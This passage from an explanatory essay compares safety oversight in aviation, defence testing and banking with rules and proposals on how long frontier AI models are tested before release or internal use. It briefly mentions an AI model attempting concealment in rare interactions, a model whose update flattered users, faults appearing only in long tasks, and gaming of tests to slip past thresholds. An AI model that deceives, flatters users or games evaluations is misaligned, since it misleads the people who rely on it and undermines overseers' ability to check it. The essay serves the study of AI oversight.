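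There is little good evidence on whether safety cases reduce accidents, because industries have often introduced them after a disaster, along with other reforms. Safety cases are also expensive to write and review. Reviewers need enough expertise to find flaws and enough independence to reject the case.

### NASA's technical authority and formal dissent

After the loss of Columbia, the accident investigation board recommended that NASA give control of technical requirements and all waivers to one independent body with no responsibility for cost or schedule. Under that arrangement, Mulloy, who managed the boosters, could not have waived Challenger's launch constraint six times. NASA set up a separate technical authority, but later moved much of the work to the engineering departments of its field centres, which are closer to the projects they judge.

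The first prominent test came in June 2006, before the shuttle's second flight since the accident. NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching because foam might still break off the fuel tank. NASA Administrator Michael Griffin overrode them. They did not appeal, because the crew of a damaged shuttle could wait on the space station for rescue. Discovery launched on 4 July and returned safely.

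Whether or not Griffin judged the risk correctly, he heard the objection before deciding, unlike the top officials in the Challenger launch. The record also showed that his advisers were worried mainly about losing the shuttle rather than the crew. NASA's formal dissent procedure encourages this kind of precision by having the two sides write a joint paper that sets out the facts they agree on, their positions and their reasons. They then send it to the next level of management. This takes time, and a junior engineer may still be reluctant to use the procedure against a manager.

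Under US flight-test rules, a manufacturer must stop the required flights whenever its test pilot is "unable or unwilling" to make one of them, and must show that it has taken corrective action before it resumes. The pilot does not have to prove that the aircraft is dangerous. But the manufacturer employs the pilot, and so might apply the kind of pressure that many of Boeing's certification staff reported.

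### The Pentagon's independent test office

The US Congress created a separate weapons-testing office, Operational Test and Evaluation, in 1983. According to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025), it did so because of concerns that the armed services were not testing weapons adequately and that Congress was not getting the information it needed. The office oversees tests in realistic conditions. POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from a group that campaigns against government waste, says these tests check whether a weapon would be useful in combat as well as whether it meets its specifications. The office cannot veto a weapon, but its director must report to Congress before a major programme enters full-rate production.

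In November 2000 the office reported that the V-22 Osprey was not "operationally suitable". This finding may have helped persuade the Pentagon to postpone full-rate production the following month, although GAO's warning and the second crash came at about the same time.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered large cuts to the Pentagon's operational testing office. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) argued that some of the office's work was redundant, was not required by law and slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported that the staff would fall from 94 to 46. Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office*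 (2025). Former defence officials quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* thought the cuts might get weapons into service faster, but at the risk of losing independent oversight.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) examined the results a year later. The office had 173 weapon programmes on its oversight list in 2025. With 46 people, that is nearly four programmes each, even if everyone assesses weapons. Staff told GAO that they had received more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They thought troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. The suspension of a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months.

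The cuts left the office's main legal duties in place but gave it far fewer people to carry them out. GAO found that the changes had also streamlined some processes. Most of its evidence of harm comes from staff who lost colleagues, and it may take years to learn from failures in service whether those staff were right. The claimed saving is about $1.7 million a year for each programme on the list, so the cuts would cost more than they save if the extra harm per programme exceeded that amount.

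### A fine for the person who signed at TSB

British regulators can personally fine senior bank managers who do not take reasonable steps to make their bank follow the rules. One case began in April 2018, when TSB, a bank with 5.2 million customers, moved its accounts to a new computer system built by SABIS, the computing arm of TSB's Spanish owner. Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, was responsible for the move and for overseeing SABIS. He had run SABIS's Spanish company before joining TSB in 2015.

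Abarca helped to persuade TSB to abandon its first date of November 2017. But almost a month before it had finished the new plan, the bank announced that it would move in early 2018. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) reports that the new plan, which emphasised testing, soon fell behind too. In January TSB's own risk staff warned that keeping to April would make it hard to follow three of the principles the bank had adopted to reduce the risk: avoiding running more work in parallel, completing a clean round of tests before the dress rehearsals, and leaving a separate period to check that late fixes had not broken anything else.

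On 5 April SABIS wrote to Abarca that it felt "comfortable", although some tests were unfinished. It relied partly on assurances from its most critical suppliers, most of which listed tasks or tests still to complete. On 17 April, without having asked SABIS for an updated confirmation, Abarca signed a statement for the board that SABIS was ready and its confirmation could "be relied upon". The letter from SABIS was not in any of the board's papers, including the 972-page main briefing document.

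TSB moved to the new system that weekend, and then had essentially no way to return to the old one. Faults affected 1.9 million customers and all 550 branches, and took until December to resolve. According to the Bank of England, the joint fine on TSB was £48.65 million. TSB also paid customers £32.7 million in redress, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB's ex-information head for IT failings*.

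The Prudential Regulation Authority fined Abarca £81,620 in April 2023. The fine was 15% of his £777,357 annual income, or £116,600, reduced by 30% because he settled. The regulator objected that he had relied on SABIS's confirmation without checking it properly, and had not made sure that TSB reassessed SABIS after problems with services already running. A manager in his position could therefore have avoided the breach by taking reasonable steps to check, even if the system had still failed. The regulator did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless.

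It is hard to tell whether such fines improve decisions. *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime*, by the law firm Macfarlanes, cites 47 open investigations into senior managers in April 2022, which shows that regulators use the rules but not that managers have become more careful. Abarca's fine came five years after the failure and was about a tenth of one year's income. Such a fine would also do little to deter a manager who, like the optimistic developer discussed earlier, believes the system is ready.

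Personal liability can also encourage managers to protect themselves with paperwork, or to delay too long, as the official did in the earlier worked example. TSB's other executives had all signed identical statements about their own departments, and Abarca's differed only in the paragraph vouching for SABIS. Some managers may decide it is safer to sign something vague, although the duty to take reasonable steps applies whatever the statement says.

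## Rules and proposals on testing time for AI models

As of December 2026, neither European Union nor US law sets a minimum number of days for testing a frontier model. An AI developer could sign off a model after one afternoon without breaking any rule about time, whereas an aircraft maker has to complete 150 or 300 hours of test flights. The existing figures for testing time come from a voluntary European code, a voluntary arrangement with the US government and companies' own promises.

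| Rule | Does it bind developers? | Testing time |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | No number of days |
| EU code of practice | Only if they sign it | At least 20 business days for most evaluations |
| US Executive Order 14409 | No | Up to 30 days of government access |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | No number of days, but large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Anthropic's pledge of November 2026 | No | 14 days before a new model may help to improve later ones |

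### The European code's 20 business days

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce their "systemic risks", which are large-scale harms such as helping someone build a biological weapon. A code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. But since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break the Act's rules on these models, so a company that doesn't sign still has to show that its testing is adequate.

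Appendix 3.4, which miclchen quotes, describes at least 20 business days, or four weeks, as "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". The word "most" allows for shorter and longer periods, since an automated quiz may take an afternoon and a study of novices working in a laboratory may take months.

The code also lets a company skip external evaluators if the new model is at least as safe as an earlier one that has already been through the process. The company can skip them too if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found none, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The first exception is easier to abuse, because the company decides that the new model is as safe as the old one before any outsider has tested it.

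AEF-1, a 2025 standard for external evaluations, gives a similar figure. According to miclchen's account of it, evaluating a substantially new system often requires at least 20 business days. This figure is based on the evaluators' workload, whereas the two-month rule for covid vaccines was based on how long harm takes to appear. Nobody has yet established how long harm from AI models takes to appear.

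### Up to 30 days for the US government

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. It told agencies to design a framework through which developers could voluntarily give the government access to some models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners". Public release may come some time after that. Because 30 days is a maximum, a company could offer three days and still follow the order's wording. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days, and that another would have made the process mandatory.

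The order applies to "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify after consulting other officials and applying a classified test. The test concerns a model's cyber capabilities, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains. The order would therefore not cover a model that was poor at hacking but good at helping people make biological weapons.

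This part of the order creates no licence or approval step, so it gives officials no power to stop a release, even if they find something alarming. But the government has other powers. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* mentions that the government delayed one of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable, by placing export controls on it.

The White House completed the framework by its August deadline but did not publish it. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. According to tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian account of an Axios story, the White House planned to share the criteria only with developers and researchers who needed them. An official said the government would not necessarily publish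 something just because it was unclassified. CBS News (2026) found on 10 September that the framework was still not public.

A developer who knew the test questions could train a model to score just below the threshold, which is a good reason to keep them secret. But this doesn't explain why the rest of the framework had to be secret. Without seeing it, outsiders cannot tell whether a model on sale had 30 days of government testing, three days or none.

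The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected instead that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch its mistakes. It suggested that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on AI companies for money, should assess the standards, and it called for public criteria for choosing trusted partners. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that the government could use its influence over the choice of partners against companies it was in conflict with.

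### Other government testing

Developers can submit models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, before release. Third Way, a centrist think tank, argues that the center's $15 million budget is too small for reliable testing and that companies can withdraw from the arrangement at any time. Third Way wants Congress to make the review compulsory and to ban the release of any model that fails.

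Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic made a similar proposal in June 2026. It called for mandatory independent tests of models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, but only for developers that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. The government would be able to block or delay a model that posed a catastrophic risk.

Third Way's and Anthropic's proposals may place the burden of proof differently. A model with an unfinished trial would stay off the market under Third Way's plan, but it might be released under Anthropic's if the government had to find a catastrophic risk before blocking it.

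The US defence department is more worried about delay. Its AI strategy of January 2026 directed officials to arrange for the latest models to enter service within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for buying them. A four-week evaluation that started on the day of release would leave two days for all the other work needed to bring a model into service. In 2025 the department had roughly halved the staff of its operational testing office. The strategy treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfectly controlled AI. That may be true in a war, but it is harder to justify for all the department's uses of a model.

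### What the developers' own rules require

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework leaves the final decision to the company's leaders and sets no minimum testing time. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had added "a mandatory alignment-evaluation gate" before wider internal use of its Astra model. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The requirement does not set a fixed number of days for the evaluation.

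Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0, in effect since February 2026, relies on published safety plans and risk reports instead of a set testing period. The chief executive and an official responsible for the policy decide together. Under earlier versions, Anthropic promised to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, but Semafor reported in February that it had dropped this promise and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Because Anthropic's rule depends on how close a rival is, it can stop applying sooner than OpenAI's, which allows weaker safeguards only after a rival has released a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

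California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the framework they publish under it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi complains that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for this law that is separate from its main policy. A promise that appears only in the main policy may therefore be harder to enforce.

A company can also avoid its own testing rule by deciding that the rule does not apply. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes Google's update of Deep Think, a version of its Gemini model. A spokesperson said that the update ran on an older model whose evaluations still applied, and later added that Google had run further safety tests. A week later,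 Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report, which suggested that Deep Think users had been using a new model all along.

On 30 November, Anthropic committed to waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making later models more capable. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company also delayed the start of its next model's main training from November to January to improve safeguards, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by then.

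Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders cannot check either claim. Nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety research, which the 14-day rule exempts. There is some evidence that the delay was real. In October, Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in a document for investors, where a false statement would have carried legal risk.

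OpenAI has given some outside evaluators more time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months, with access to unreleased models, training data and staff. Any single launch date will limit their work less than it would if they arrived three weeks beforehand.

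Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may remove confidential information from them but may not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. It can still report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. thezvi welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

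### What evaluators can see, and time to consider the results

Charnock and colleagues separate the length of an evaluation from the evaluators' access to the model and information about it, because 20 days of typing questions into a model is less useful than 20 days of studying how it works. Their scale for time runs from no access before release, through less than a week, to more than 20 business days. They combine access and information into three levels, which they match to the three standards of "appropriate" access in the European code.

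| Level | What evaluators can do | When it might suit | Standard in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Question the model and read its answers, with minimal background information | A minor update, or a model with low systemic risk | Best practice |
| AL2 | See some of its internal workings, with substantial information | A significant jump in capability | State of the art |
| AL3 | Inspect all of its internal workings and train it further, with comprehensive information | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the results | More innovative |

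Better access can also make each day of testing more productive. An evaluator who sees the probability the model assigns to each possible word gets a less noisy result from each test than one who sees only the word it outputs. But Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator could use those probabilities to work out secrets such as the model's size. They suggest protections that other industries already use, including accounts that expire automatically.

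The last condition for AL3 is broader than it seems, since most serious evaluations before a release are meant to influence that release. Charnock and colleagues offer the levels as descriptions, and acknowledge that the code does not define what "appropriate" means in practice.

Even a long evaluation can end just before a launch, leaving little time to interpret the results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, developed with advice from 23 experts. Developers would report, among other things, how much time they allowed for interpreting the results before deployment. For METR's evaluation of GPT-5, for example, that time was at most six days.

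STREAM also asks developers to describe notable disagreements about what the results mean, and to state which results would have changed their conclusions. If Google had followed such a standard with Bard, readers might have learned that the reviewers opposed the launch. McCaslin and colleagues let developers withhold dangerous details from the public if they give those details to an independent body. But the developer writes the report and decides which disagreements are notable. The standard covers how well a company reports its tests, so a company that allowed one day for testing could score highly if it disclosed this.

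### A fixed wait before internal use

Most of these arrangements concern release outside the company, although internal use can do harm before then. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) adds that thieves could steal a model before anyone uses it.

In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes a legal minimum wait before a company can use a new model internally for anything except safety testing. The minimum would start at 10 calendar days and might rise to 90, because some problems take longer to appear, such as those that arise in long tasks or when many copies of a model work together.

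The waiting period would start when the developer files a hash with an auditor. A hash is a short code calculated from the model's exact weights, and it changes if anyone alters them. The auditor can use it to confirm that the version in use is the one filed, without holding a copy of the model. Developers would file versions throughout training and could keep training while they waited. annawang decided against requiring them to pause training because they might then submit fewer versions for testing.

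The rule would apply to a family of models as soon as one version was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its waiting period. A developer could not avoid the rule by making many small improvements, because each version would be compared with that same model. Weak models would be exempt, and a developer that wrongly claimed an exemption would face a penalty.

In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use of one named version for one incident, such as repairing damage from a harmful model already in circulation. A public body would then confirm or cancel the permission. This arrangement would be stricter than the launch constraint on Challenger, which Lawrence Mulloy could both impose and waive.

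Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, recommends a narrower rule to Congress. A company with a much more capable model could not use it to improve future models for an initial period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. The company's staff could use the model for other work during that time. The rule is meant to slow AI development as well as find faults, and most of the published criticism concerns the slowdown.

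*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a mathematical model of AI progress to estimate how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed it by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Amodei had hoped that slower progress would give an extra year or two.

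The effect is small because researchers keep using earlier models during testing. Suppose a company finishes a better model every 30 days. Under a 60-day testing rule, its researchers are always two models behind the newest one, but they still get a better model every month.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. He considers this helpful but too short, and stresses that the estimates are very uncertain. They also come from the same group's model that Gould and Bostock used, so the agreement between the two sets of estimates is not independent confirmation. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is more dismissive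 of the 14-day pledge. He supposes that Anthropic would need six more generations of models to reach a critical level of capability, in which case the 14-day waits would total 84 days.

Governments could instead limit the share of a company's computing power that goes into making models more capable. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) tentatively rate this limit as equal to or slightly better than a required wait before staff use a new model. They would prefer both, because the limit slows research immediately and the wait has longer-term benefits. However, a limit alone does not give testers time with a finished model before staff start using it.

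None of these calculations estimates how many faults testers would find during the wait, though that number matters more for annawang's proposal. A wait that hardly slowed the industry could still be worthwhile if the faults appeared in the first ten days.

### A number of days or a condition to be met

A fixed wait is much easier to check than a condition such as "the model is safe enough for internal use", because an auditor can simply compare two dates, while a condition requires somebody to judge the evidence. Lifland expects disputes over such judgements to be unavoidable because the science of assessing AI risk is still immature. A fixed wait also protects junior testers, who might otherwise lose an argument with an executive over whether day four is too early.

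However, the dates do not show how much testing was done between them. A developer could file a hash, leave the model untested for nine days and run a few quick checks on the tenth. A legal minimum may also become the normal length, so that staff who ask for 25 days have to explain why the legal ten are not enough. An auditor would need test records as well as dates, and a way to check that the company was not using a model whose hash it had never filed.

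Developers can manipulate conditions more subtly. If a developer may use a model once it passes a set of tests, the developer can keep adjusting the model until it passes, without making it safer in other respects. The developer can also stop testing at the first acceptable result, as the applicant does in Henry and Ottaviani's economic model.

A condition usually delays release less than a fixed wait does when the model is safe and easy to test. A fixed wait delays harmless and dangerous models equally, and Cessna made a similar complaint about test flights for simple aircraft. But a condition can delay a good model indefinitely if nobody knows what evidence would satisfy it, whereas a company can plan around a fixed wait of ten days.

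For rare faults, a rule should specify the number and realism of the tests. Testers would have needed more than 300,000 realistic interactions to catch the rare attempts at concealment by Claude Mythos Preview. They could have run about 30,000 a day for ten days, or all of them in one day on ten times as many computers.

If a model starts to misbehave only in the third week of a continuous task, testers can't discover this in ten days, however many copies they run. With a 30-day wait, they would see it in any copy they started in the first nine days. A sensible rule could require a developer to wait a minimum number of days, based on the slowest fault that people have reason to expect, and then to meet a condition before using the model. Amodei's plan partly does this by pairing the wait with mandatory testing and an agency that can extend the wait.

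### Legal protection for staff who object

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of frontier models from punishing employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents for reporting dangers. This covers many in-house testers but not external evaluators. The law protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above the employee or a colleague with the power to investigate, but not to journalists.

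An employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

This legal protection does not fully fit the complaint that a trial was too short. A tester who thinks that nobody yet knows whether a model is safe may be unable to point to a specific danger. The tester is in a stronger position if managers skipped a test that the company had promised in its published framework, because that could be a breach of the law. If the company did not state in the framework how long tests should last, a short trial breaks no promise. A company that published a minimum testing time would therefore also give its staff better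 legal protection. The law would probably not have helped the testers who felt that GPT-4o's flattering update was slightly off, because neither the danger nor the company's procedures fitted the law's terms.

If an employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway for legitimate reasons. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel for reports, send monthly updates to the person who used it and brief their directors every quarter. A warning that reaches the directors is less likely to be lost than the one about Challenger's seals, but a quarterly briefing could easily come after the model's launch.

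New York's RAISE Act, which also regulates frontier models, does not take effect until January 2027. The state's general whistleblower law already protects workers who object to or refuse to take part in something they reasonably believe is illegal or a substantial and specific danger to the public. That could cover an engineer who refuses to sign. Neither state's law lets the engineer stop the release, and the company can ask someone else to sign.
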